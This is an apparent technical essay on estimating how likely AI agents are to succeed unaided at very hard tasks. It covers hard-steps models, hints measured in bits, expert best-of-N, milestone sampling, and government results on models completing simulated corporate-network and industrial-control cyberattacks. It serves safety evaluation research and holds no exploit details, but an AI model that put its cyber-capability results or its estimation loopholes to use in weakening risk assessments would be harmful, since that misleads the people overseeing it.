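The derivation assumes that the system loses only time when it fails, that each step is very hard relative to the time available, and that the chance of success stays constant while the system works on a step. The last assumption may well not hold for an AI agent, since it can learn from its failures or get stuck repeating them.

The result still holds under some of these changes. According to Overcoming Bias' *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous extended it to steps whose chance of success rises in proportion to the time spent on them. Each step's difficulty is still a constant multiplier, so it cancels as before. If the system learns quickly at one step and not at all at another, the two will take different times in successful runs, but the difference will reflect the pattern of learning rather than how hard each step was.

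Aldous also extended the result to branching paths, where several routes compete at each stage. This matters for AI agents, which usually have more than one way to approach a problem. *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) gives a mathematical argument that having many possible routes doesn't undermine the theory.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that Earth's history may have had no hard steps at all. Some steps may have had to wait for a suitable environment and then happened fairly readily. On this view, humans appeared late because the conditions they needed took billions of years to develop. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

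Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that the major steps are roughly evenly spaced, and that the typical gap between them is close to how much longer Earth will stay habitable. He argued that this would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps. The five steps that Mills and colleagues examined are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest. This spacing fits the hard-steps model, but five events are a small sample, and the model predicts widely scattered gaps.

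Mills and colleagues dispute whether evenly spaced events are evidence of hard steps. The mathematical result is that hard steps lead to similar durations, which holds even if they are right about Earth. But their objection also applies to AI systems, since a successful run may spend four hours on a step only because a network scan takes four hours.

A very hard step can also take almost no time. Hanson and colleagues' version of the model includes "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and can't be retried. A login page that locks the account after one wrong password is one example. If the system guesses the password correctly, the record of the run will show a one-second login, whether the chance of success was one in ten or one in a trillion.

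## Measuring help in bits instead of counting hints

Evaluators could weigh each hint by how much it helps instead of adding one for every hint. A hint that gives away a password would count as 3.3 bits if the system had a one in ten chance of guessing it, and 39.9 bits if the chance was one in a trillion.

The ideal cost of a hint is the factor by which it raises the chance of success, converted to bits:

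cost = log₂ [P(success | hint) / P(success)].

Tasks D and E each need about one hint, but that hint provides 13.3 bits of help in Task D (P = 10⁻⁴) and 99.7 bits in Task E (P = 10⁻³⁰). A hint that makes no difference provides zero bits, and a misleading one provides a negative number of bits. If a system receives several hints, their bits add up, as long as the evaluators measure each hint with the earlier ones in place. Once the hints make success certain, the total equals the surprisal of the whole task.

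The P(success) in this formula is the unaided success probability that the evaluators are trying to find. They can measure P(success | hint) with a few dozen assisted runs, but to calculate P(success) from it they need to know how many bits of help the hint gave, which they can't calculate without P(success). So the formula defines what a good measure of help should equal but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

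The same kind of formula works well where both probabilities are available. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how much an input helps a model predict a label. It compares a model that sees the input with one that doesn't, subtracting the second model's log-probability for the correct label from the first's. A classifier outputs these probabilities directly, however small they are. An AI agent doesn't output its probability of breaking into a network, because that probability is spread over an enormous number of possible runs. Evaluators have to substitute a probability they can obtain.

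### Charging by position in a list

Expert best-of-N, a method from Google DeepMind, uses the position of a useful action in a ranked list. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Each time the agent has to write a message, the evaluators sample N possible continuations.
2. They sort the continuations by the probability the model gives to each.
3. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress.
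4. If the expert picks position i, the evaluators charge log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, and the agent carries on from that continuation.

A pick at position 1 counts as 1 bit of help, position 2 as 2.6 bits and position 10 as 6.8 bits. The formula effectively gives position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Each of these equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so when they are added over all positions, everything cancels except the initial 1, and the probabilities sum to one as they should. The evaluators estimate P by multiplying the probabilities of all the positions the expert picked.

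But these probabilities are the same for every step of every task, so they can be badly wrong for a particular step. Suppose a task has twenty easy steps and the expert always accepts the first continuation. The method counts 20 bits and estimates P at about one in a million, even if the agent would almost always succeed alone.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can convert the total number of bits into a reliable probability of success. An evaluator could take an easy task and keep adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", until its total matched that of a hard task, but the two tasks would still have very different success rates.

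With a bottleneck step, the method can err in the other direction, by overestimating the chance of the right move. If N is 10, it assigns at most 6.8 bits to any step, because the tenth position is the last. Suppose each continuation has a one in a thousand chance of being the right move. The right move will appear in about 1% of batches of ten, and the method will then put its probability at 1/110 or higher, which is at least nine times too high. In the other 99% of batches, the right move is missing and the run fails. If the chance were 10⁻¹², the right move would appear in about one in 100 billion batches, and the method would still assign it at most 6.8 bits.

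The estimate of P therefore depends heavily on how the evaluators treat failed runs. If they leave the failures out, they average only over the lucky batches and overestimate P. Counting the failures as zeros lowers the average, but then they need enough batches to see the right move at all, as they would with plain sampling.

If an expert judged every continuation instead of stopping at the first good one, easy steps could count as zero bits of help. When k of the N continuations would work, the natural measure is log₂(N/k) bits, which is zero when all of them would work. But with N = 10, a step would then count for at most 3.3 bits, and the measure would still give no value for a move that never appeared.

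Højmark and colleagues tested expert best-of-N on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems, using GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5. They measured the actual success rate on each task from 100 unaided runs. They then estimated that rate from three assisted runs, with 16 continuations at each step, leaving out any assisted run that failed. All ten estimates were too low, and five are shown here.

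| Task | Actual success rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 0.2% |
| Write and reuse a script for a number sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 5.0% |
| Edit a script, run it and edit it again | 3% | 0.8% |

The method even rated the doubling task, the easiest of the ten, as harder than the script-editing task, the hardest. The doubling task's low estimate may come entirely from the method counting at least one bit for each pick. The task has eight stages, so even eight picks at position 1 would give an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%.

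Højmark and colleagues trace the problem to the factor 1/(i(i + 1)). They compare expert best-of-N to importance sampling, which draws samples from a changed distribution and weights each by a likelihood ratio to correct for the change. The correct ratio is close to 1 when almost any continuation would make progress, but the factor in expert best-of-N is never above 1/2. They think different position probabilities might help slightly but wouldn't fully solve the problem.

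The experiment had no task with a severe bottleneck, since even the hardest had a success rate of 3%. It therefore shows only that the method underestimates P on fairly easy tasks. The overestimate for bottleneck steps needs no experiment to establish it, because it follows from the limit on the charge.

### The likelihood of the hint's text

An evaluator can also calculate, without sampling, how likely a language model is to write a given text. The model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens gives the chance that the model would write exactly that text. This takes a single pass through the model, and a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is as easy to compute as one of 1/10. The evaluator could write down the command the system is missing and calculate how likely the unaided system is to produce it.

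However, this is the probability of only one wording, and the step probability is higher if other wordings would also pass. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured this effect for memorised passages. They gave Llama 1 13B, an older model from Meta, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14% chance of continuing with the book's exact words, and at least a 36% chance of producing either those words or one of two near-identical continuations. For some other passages, the exact wording had a probability of zero, while near-copies had a combined probability of over 85%.

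With memorised text, only close copies count. A step in an agent's task may allow far more variation, since the agent could use different commands or run the same ones in a different order. Suppose a hint's text has a surprisal of 120 bits. If about 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely texts would also work, the step has a surprisal of only 20 bits, or a probability of about one in a million. If there are only 2¹⁰ such texts, the step has a surprisal of 110 bits, even though the hint's text is as likely as before.

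The result also depends on where the evaluator inserts the text. Many systems reason at length before acting, and a command that is very unlikely at the start of their output may be quite likely after a page of relevant reasoning.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the likelihood a model assigned to a written solution was a poor predictor of its success. They ranked seven models that each solved less than 1% of a set of competition mathematics problems by the likelihood each assigned to the reference solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is chance, this ranking scored 0.33. Ranking the models by about two unaided attempts per problem worked as well. On a second benchmark, with another group of weak models, the likelihood ranking scored −0.05. These models were very close in ability, which makes them hard to rank by any method.

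If writing the text is enough to pass the step, the text's likelihood is a lower limit on the step probability. A hundred failures give an upper limit of about 3/100. With a 120-bit text, the step probability could then be anywhere between about 10⁻³⁶ and 3/100.

### Paying for answers

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures help in a way that allows for different wordings and doesn't require token probabilities, which many developers don't release. Its aim is to set a lower limit on the chance that a model would come up with the main idea of a research paper it had never seen. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the idea and states a probability for each answer. A second model, the guide, knows the idea and selects an answer. If the first model gave that answer probability p, the selection counts as −log₂ p bits of help. Once the first model submits an idea, a third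 model judges whether it matches the paper's.

In their illustration, the hidden idea is ResNet, a well-known design for image-recognition networks. One of the model's questions is which field the idea belongs to. The model gives computer vision a probability of 0.30, so that answer provides 1.74 bits of help. Three answers, totaling 7.38 bits, are enough for the model to reach the idea.

This avoids the circularity because the model commits to its probabilities before the guide answers. Imagine running the same model without a guide and having it choose its own answers at random, using the probabilities it stated. With 7.38 bits of answers, it would choose the same three about once in 167 runs and then arrive at the same idea. It might also reach the idea by other routes, so its true chance of success is at least that high. Wen and colleagues prove the general result. If K is the total cost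 of a guided run, including a charge when the judge accepts the idea only some of the time, then

P(success without the guide) ≥ average of 2^(−K) ≥ 2^(−average K).

The first average can be much higher than the second, because runs that need few bits contribute most of it. If the AI needs 10 bits of help in half of the guided runs and 50 in the other half, the first average gives a limit of about one in 2,000, and the second gives one in a billion.

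Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 papers published between May and September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra needed medians of 69.9 to 71.6 bits of help. Seventy bits corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²¹, which is far too low to measure by repeated sampling. The median for GLM 5.3, the only one of the five with open weights, was 102.4 bits. For that model, reproducing the summaries of the ideas word for word would have taken 1,147 bits, so most of the text's surprisal came from wording and details that the judge didn't require.

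Measuring answers in bits can also show where the difficulty is concentrated, which a count of questions would hide. In Claude Opus 5's successful runs, requests for a missing keyword made up 190 of the 691 questions and submissions but about 61% of the bits. If none of the model's suggested phrases was right, the guide could have it guess the phrase's first two letters and then suggest phrases that began with them. These letter hints accounted for 20% of the keyword selections but 45% of the keyword bits. They let the method measure help with a phrase the model hadn't suggested, whereas expert best-of-N has no measure for a move that never appears among the samples.

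The guide can also make the model redo a step, which adds extra bits. Accepting the first try adds only 0.07 bits, so twenty easy steps would add 1.5 bits, compared with 20 bits under expert best-of-N.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RE-SEARCH* that the number of bits depends on how a model reports probabilities as well as on its ability to find the idea. If a model would choose the right answer half the time but states a probability of 1%, it is counted as needing 6.6 bits of help instead of 1. Gao and colleagues avoid stated probabilities in their game, where models ask up to 100 questions and each answer is yes, no or unknown. Each answer can convey at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, so a whole game can convey at most 158. Counting 1.58 bits for every question would still overstate the help, since most models made nearly all their progress in the first 30 questions.

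The number of bits also depends on how the model asks questions. On a separate set of 40 papers, Wen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra submit eight candidate ideas at once instead of one. Under a more lenient judge, the median number of bits it needed fell from 63.7 to 53.1, which raises the lower limit on its probability of success about 1,500-fold. The limit applies to a model that asks these questions and answers them at random according to its stated probabilities. In the main experiment, the model also received a prepared list of 3,035 research topics to work through. A model simply asked for an idea could have a lower chance of success than the limit, so the limit doesn't necessarily apply to P.

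Wen and colleagues also calculate how far the measured help can exceed the true surprisal. For a guide that always leads the model to success and never picks answers at random, the average excess equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guided runs and the successful unguided ones, which measures how differently the two are distributed. If 1,024 routes to success are equally likely and the guide always takes the same one, the measured help is 10 bits too high. But calculating the excess requires knowing how successful unguided runs are distributed, and for a very hard task nobody has any to study.

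A low number of bits would therefore support an argument that a system is dangerous. If the guided runs used 20 bits of help, the system has at least about a one in a million chance of success when it answers its own questions. A developer who wants to show that the chance is below one in a billion can't rely on a figure of 70 bits, because the guide may have missed a route that needs only 25.

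## What experiments with hints and partial progress show

Researchers can test how evenly a task's difficulty is spread across its steps by showing a model more and more of a solution and seeing when it starts to succeed. *Hint Tuning* describes such an experiment on 90 competition mathematics problems, 60 from the American AIME exams and 30 from HMMT, a tournament for high-school students.

### Growing hints on competition problems

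The experiment used two versions of a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The reasoning version writes long working before it answers and often checks its work, while the instruct version gives much shorter answers. The researchers split the reasoning version's working into "episodes", starting a new one wherever the model wrote something like "let me verify". They then gave the instruct version each problem with the first k episodes, beginning with k = 0, and recorded the smallest k that led to a correct answer as the minimum effective hint, or K*. If no hint was enough, they set K* to the total number of episodes.

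Between 36% and 50% of the problems needed no hint, and another 23% to 33% became solvable with part of the working. When hints helped, the instruct version needed only 27.5% of the episodes.

Longer hints didn't steadily help. On 68% to 75% of the problems, the model could succeed with one hint and then fail with a longer one. On the rest, once it had succeeded with a hint, it also succeeded with every longer one. The researchers attribute this to a few pivotal episodes, and to extra ones that distract the model.

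This fits the idea that a few steps hold most of the difficulty, but there are two other possible explanations. One is chance. If a model has a 90% chance of success at each of 20 hint lengths and gets one try at each, it will succeed at all 20 only about one time in eight, even though the extra help never hurts it. The other is that a reasoning model often reaches an answer early and spends the later episodes checking it. A short hint may then already contain the answer, which would make K* small however the difficulty is spread.

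K* doesn't measure a model's chance of solving a problem unaided, for the same reason that a hint count doesn't. If the model first solves each of two problems after seeing five episodes, K* is 5 for both, even if its unaided chance was one in a hundred on the first and one in a trillion on the second.

To express each episode's effect in bits, the researchers would have to compare success rates with and without it. A rise from one success in eight to six in eight would be about 2.6 bits. They sampled eight responses per problem when comparing the two versions. With that many, the lowest rate above zero is 1/8, so the largest increase they could measure is 3 bits.

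Average success rates have the same problem. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, gave a model longer and longer parts of the solutions to difficult problems from MATH, a standard collection. Its average success rate rose from 9.1% with no help to 79% with the full solution. That is an 8.7-fold increase, or 3.1 bits, but a typical problem may not have become 3.1 bits easier. The unaided average would also be about 9% if the model always solved 9% of the problems and had a one in a trillion chance on each of the rest.

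The 79% success rate also shows that a hint doesn't always get a model past a difficult step, since the model failed about a fifth of the time even when given the whole solution. The threshold model of hinting assumes that hints always work. If a system fails after a hint, it may have misread or ignored the hint, so the failure isn't good evidence of a second difficult step.

### Steps completed in simulated attacks

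Evaluators can also learn from how far a system gets without help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the steps that models complete in two simulated attacks, the 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A model generally has to complete the early steps before it can try the later ones.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 steps.

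The 22 completed steps were more than two-thirds of the 32 in the attack, but they corresponded to only about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for all of it, by the estimate used at the time. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the other ten. Expert time isn't the same as surprisal, but this difference is one reason not to treat the steps as equal.

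The first full completions came two months later. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also reported a completion by Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July.

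The table shows the average number of steps and the number of completed runs. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Completed runs | Average steps in failed runs | Completion rate if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none | 11 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 22% |
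| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 | 25% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 | 46% |
| Leading US models, July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | about 22 | 79% |

(The bottom row assumes that the 28.5-step average covers the two models with the most completed runs.)

Models with higher averages completed the attack more often, but part of that relationship is automatic because each completed run adds 32 steps to the total. Without the completed runs, Mythos Preview's average falls from 22 steps to about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average, and Opus 4.6 never finished. Kimi K3's failed runs ended slightly earlier in the attack than those of Opus 4.6, yet Kimi K3 finished once. So the average separates models that often finish from models that rarely do, but progress in failed runs was a weak guide to which models could finish at all.

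The last column shows the completion rate each average would imply if a model had the same chance of passing every step. For example, an average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% chance of passing each step and a 22% chance of completing all 32. The actual completion rate is lower in every row. Ten runs per model are too few to draw firm conclusions from any one row, and some runs may have ended because the budget ran out. Still, harder later steps would produce such a shortfall.

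The average number of steps completed is an even worse guide to the chance of finishing when one step is a severe bottleneck. A system that always completed the first 22 steps but had a one in a trillion chance of passing the next would average 22. Mythos Preview also averaged 22, and it finished three times in ten. If the hypothetical system's chance were one in ten thousand, its average would still be within a hundredth of a step of 22.

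Two models can also diverge after similar early progress. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and nothing in its early progress indicated that it would stall.

AISI warns that the progress curves don't show why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for a step, or it may be unable to keep planning and acting over a long task. Starting fresh runs just after step 11, with a full token budget, would help distinguish these explanations. A model that still failed immediately would probably lack the skill, while one that made good progress would more likely have stalled because of the task's length.

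A model can also stall because its token budget is too small. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could complete the corporate network with less than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, even models that finish most of their runs at 100 million would have finished none.

Opus 4.6's ten failures rule out only completion rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that its rate was below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 failed runs. AISI puts the cost of one full-length run at about $85, so the total would be around $2.5 million.

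On the industrial control system, partial progress did little to predict success. The best models released by February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the attack's 7 steps and never got past the third. In April, Mythos Preview also failed to complete the attack. AISI noted that the model got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of the network, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

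This jump shows that full completions can quickly follow a low step count. An evaluator who read 1.4 out of 7 as a large margin of safety would have been wrong within a few months. The jump doesn't prove that one step was the bottleneck, since the newer version may have improved at every step.

ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real software flaws and gives credit for intermediate milestones on the way to a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it reached the final milestone on none of the tasks, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average. The 41 failures put Kimi K3's average rate of reaching the final milestone below about 7%, and its 32% score doesn't narrow that range further.

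### Forecasting benchmark scores from hints

The best evidence for graded hints comes from van Adrichem and colleagues, who wanted to predict a large model's benchmark score before anyone trained it. Developers usually make such predictions by fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of smaller models. This often fails on difficult benchmarks because the smaller models all score close to zero, so there is no trend to extend. Hints raise the smaller models' scores enough to make a trend visible.

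The researchers varied the amount of help through a hint level, H, and tried three kinds of hint:

- *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a written solution, with H as the fraction shown.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution but hides a random selection of its words, with H as the fraction left visible.
- *Logit mixing* lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The method adds H times the teacher's scores to the model's own.

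For the first two methods, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that models couldn't simply copy it.

On each benchmark, accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level and with the size of the model. The researchers fitted both effects with one formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C is the model's scale, measured as the base-10 logarithm of its training computation or its number of parameters. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A is the highest accuracy that help and scale can produce, L is the lower end of the curve, and the formula never predicts an accuracy below the floor F. The βs are fitted constants.

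The formula adds the effects of hints and scale inside σ. One extra unit of H has the same effect as β₂/β₁ extra units of C, so if that ratio were 2, one unit of help would match a hundredfold increase in training computation. Weak models with hints can therefore substitute for a stronger model without them. To make a forecast, the researchers fit the formula to small models at every hint level, then put in the large model's scale and set H to zero.

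They tested the method on five combinations of model family and benchmark, covering school mathematics, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models without hints. In the most extreme case, the ordinary law was fitted to only two small models and predicted that a larger one would score close to 100% on AIME, but the true score was 12%. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts was off by 3 points. This average beat the ordinary law in 17 of 19 comparisons.

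The forecasts depended on averaging. On the school mathematics problems, truncation and masking erred in opposite directions for far larger models, with one forecasting much too low and the other much too high. Their average did well partly because these errors cancelled. For logit mixing, the researchers trained extra copies of the smaller models from different random starting points and averaged their scores, which cut the mean error from 10.2 points to 3.3.

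### What the shape of the curve shows

With truncation, accuracy barely changed until the model had seen most of the solution, whereas in *Hint Tuning* about a quarter of the episodes was enough. These results aren't directly comparable because the hints were different. *Hint Tuning* used long working that may have contained the answer early on, while the truncation experiment used solutions with the answer removed. K* also records the first success on problems the model could solve with hints, while the truncation curves average over every problem, including those the model never solves.

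A late rise doesn't mean the hardest step comes last, as Tasks A and B show. Task A has ten 4-bit steps, while Task B has nine 1-bit steps and one 31-bit step. Suppose a hint takes the system past the first few steps and leaves it to complete the rest.

| Steps covered by the hint | Task A | Task B, hard step last | Task B, hard step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
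| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.2% |
| 5 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 25% |
| 9 | 6% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Task A all ten steps are equally hard, yet the success rate stays below 1% until the hint covers nine of them. The chances of completing each remaining step multiply, so each extra step in the hint makes success 16 times more likely. A graph of accuracy would still look nearly flat for most of its length.

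The early jump in the right-hand column correctly shows that the bottleneck is the first step. But every later entry would be the same if that step had 100 bits instead of 31.

The average success rate on a benchmark can rise smoothly with hint length even if success on each problem jumps suddenly. Suppose each problem goes from almost impossible to almost certain when the hint reaches one particular passage of the solution, and that this passage comes at a different point in each solution. As the hints get longer, they reach the passage in more of the problems, so the average rises gradually. The smooth curves that van Adrichem and colleagues found are therefore compatible with severe bottlenecks in individual problems.

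### Why the type of hint matters

Some hints don't improve forecasts. As a control, the researchers considered a method that gives the correct answer with probability H and otherwise leaves the model to work alone. The model's accuracy is then H + (1 − H)a, where a is its accuracy without hints. If a is zero for all the small models, they all score H. Their scores rise as H increases, but don't show which model is closer to succeeding alone.

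The researchers proved a general version of this. If the score with hints depends only on the hint level and the score without hints, the hinted results can't improve the best possible forecast. To improve it, hints must leave the model some work that depends on its ability, so that a nearly capable model gains more than one that is far from capable.

A hint that takes a system completely past a bottleneck step fails this condition. Once the system has the hint, its chance of success is the product of its chances of completing the other steps, which is the same whether its chance of completing the bottleneck step alone was 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹². A partial hint is more informative because the system still has to do part of the bottleneck step itself.

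The same nominal amount of help can also affect models differently. When van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing on the Qwen2.5 models, some smaller models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models spread probability more evenly across the possible next tokens, so the teacher's scores overrode theirs more easily. When the teacher and the tested model had different top tokens at H = 1, the teacher's token ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the smallest model but 37% of the time with one 14 times larger. Rescaling the teacher's scores largely fixed the problem. A similar problem is likely when evaluators give two systems the same written hint, since one may make better use of it.

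### Ranking models that almost always fail

Hints can also help compare models whose accuracies are all close to zero. The researchers used the same two groups of weak models that they had ranked by the likelihood of written solutions. Each group had seven models. Their average accuracies ranged from 0.06% to 0.81% on AIME in one group and from 1.7% to 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam in the other. To establish the correct order, the researchers ran each model without hints 4,096 times per AIME problem and 1,024 times per exam question. They then tested how well much smaller samples could recover that order.

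One attempt per problem with a truncation hint ranked models about as well as five unaided attempts on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam. Compared with one unaided attempt, it raised agreement with the correct ranking by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on Humanity's Last Exam, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Hints spread the models' scores further apart, and wider gaps take fewer attempts to detect.

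Hinted scores have a bias that more attempts can't remove, because a model that uses hints well doesn't always do best alone. The method therefore gives the hinted score less weight as the number of unaided attempts grows. The best hint level differed between benchmarks. On AIME, showing 70% of the solution worked best and showing all of it did much worse, while on Humanity's Last Exam the full solution gave the best ranking. Masking hints didn't help at all on AIME, because some model families gained from them faster than others.

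A risk assessment might need a different ranking of models from the one by average accuracy, even if that one is perfect. On Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers also ranked the seven models by how many questions they solved at least once in several attempts. With 5 attempts per question, the two rankings agreed fairly well (0.62), but with 50 attempts they barely agreed (0.05). A model can raise its average by solving a few questions reliably, but a model with a small chance on many questions can rank higher when one success in 50 attempts is enough. Those small chances matter most for a task that people will attempt millions of times.

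### From a benchmark average to one task

The forecasting method works because it uses results from several models to predict average scores over many problems, and because those scores are well above zero. The largest school mathematics model scored 25.9%, for example. An evaluator who wants P for one very hard task has none of these advantages. A model's average over the 256 school mathematics problems would fall by only 0.4 percentage points if one problem changed from certain to impossible for it.

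The formula also can't be used to measure a very small P, because its predictions never fall below a floor, F. For logit mixing on the school mathematics problems, the fitted value of F was 2.5%, slightly above the real unaided accuracy of most of the smaller models. The formula would predict at least 2.5% for a model with 1% accuracy and also for one with a one in a trillion chance per problem. The floor hardly matters for predicting a score of 25.9%.

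Someone might still apply the idea to a single task by measuring success at several hint levels and extending the trend in bits down to no hint. Suppose a system succeeds half the time when it sees 60% of the solution and once in 16 attempts when it sees 50%. Removing that tenth of the solution raises its surprisal from 1 bit to 4. If surprisal kept rising by 3 bits per tenth, it would reach 19 bits with no hint, so P would be about one in 500,000.

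Now suppose the first fifth of the solution also contains a 40-bit bottleneck step. The true total is then 59 bits, and P is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Both measurements would be unchanged, because the hints covered that step. Testing with only the first tenth of the solution wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because the system would almost certainly fail every time with or without the bottleneck.

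Testing several models doesn't remove this difficulty. If larger models need steadily less help on most of the task, the formula will fit those results well, but the bottleneck may depend on a fact or skill that none of the tested models has. The evaluator would need to see models complete the bottleneck step with hints that leave them some of it to do. When such partial hints exist, graded help can be informative about a single task.

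Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test safety evaluations, but they recommend doing so in future work. They suggest giving an AI agent a hint by replaying part of a successful run and letting the agent finish from there. The agent would start from a prepared state copied from a real success, so for a task that no system has completed, a human would have to supply the run.

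## Milestone estimates and records of failure when one step dominates

Evaluators can also use prepared states to estimate P itself, by measuring one step at a time. Google DeepMind introduced this milestone method in 2024, when it tested its Gemini models for dangerous capabilities. The evaluators run the system many times from just before each milestone and stop each run when it passes that milestone or fails. They then multiply together the fraction of runs that passed each milestone.

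If a system attempts each of three milestones 100 times and passes them 50, 20 and 10 times, the estimate of P is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. DeepMind used expert best-of-N, which measures the expert's help in bits, only where a system couldn't pass a milestone.

### How many runs the method saves

Each run at a step either succeeds or fails, so after nᵢ runs the estimate of pᵢ has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ. Dividing by pᵢ² gives its relative variance, (1 − pᵢ)/(nᵢpᵢ). If the estimates are independent and these terms are small, the relative variance of the product is close to their sum:

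relative variance of the estimate of P ≈ Σ (1 − pᵢ)/(nᵢpᵢ).

The relative error is the square root of this, so an error of 10% requires a sum of 0.01.

If a task with a success probability of 10⁻⁶ has six steps that each succeed with probability 0.1, each step adds 9/n to the relative variance of the estimate, where n is the number of runs per step. The total is 54/n, so evaluators need 5,400 runs of each step, or about 32,000 in all, for a relative standard error of 10%. If five steps are certain to succeed and the sixth succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, the sixth alone adds about 10⁶/n. Evaluators then need 10⁸ runs of that step, the same number that end-to-end sampling would take.

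The difference comes from how often each step gets tested. When all six steps are hard, only one end-to-end run in 100,000 reaches the last step, so nearly all the effort goes into retesting the early ones. Starting runs from prepared states lets evaluators test every step as often as necessary. But when the first five steps always succeed, every end-to-end run already reaches the hard step, so starting just before it adds no tests.

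Højmark and colleagues proved that N runs per milestone never give a larger variance than N end-to-end runs. The two variances are equal when all the difficulty is in one step.

The table gives the number of runs needed for a 10% error. It includes Tasks A and B, which have the same P but spread their difficulty differently.

| Task | P | Milestone method | End-to-end sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
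| Six steps at 1/10 | 10⁻⁶ | 32,400 | 10⁸ |
| Five certain steps, one at 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Task A: ten steps at 1/16 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 150,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Task B: nine steps at 1/2, one at 2⁻³¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

In Task B the method saves a factor of about 512, because only one end-to-end run in 512 gets through the nine easy steps. It removes the cost of reaching the bottleneck but not the cost of passing it. (A run from a milestone is also shorter than a run of the whole task. If the bottleneck takes a tenth of the task's time, the bill falls by another factor of ten.)

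With too few runs, the estimate is nearly always zero. Suppose evaluators test a step that succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, and each test consists of 100 runs. In about 9,999 tests out of 10,000, they will see no success. In the remaining test they will see one success and estimate the probability at 1%, ten thousand times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but no single estimate is close to the true probability.

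### Where to spend the runs

Evaluators with a fixed number of runs can do better than an equal split. Let oᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ be the odds of failing step i. One extra run at that step lowers the relative variance by about oᵢ/nᵢ². If the reduction were larger at one step than at another, moving a run to it would improve the estimate. The best allocation therefore makes the reductions equal, which gives

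nᵢ proportional to √oᵢ = √((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

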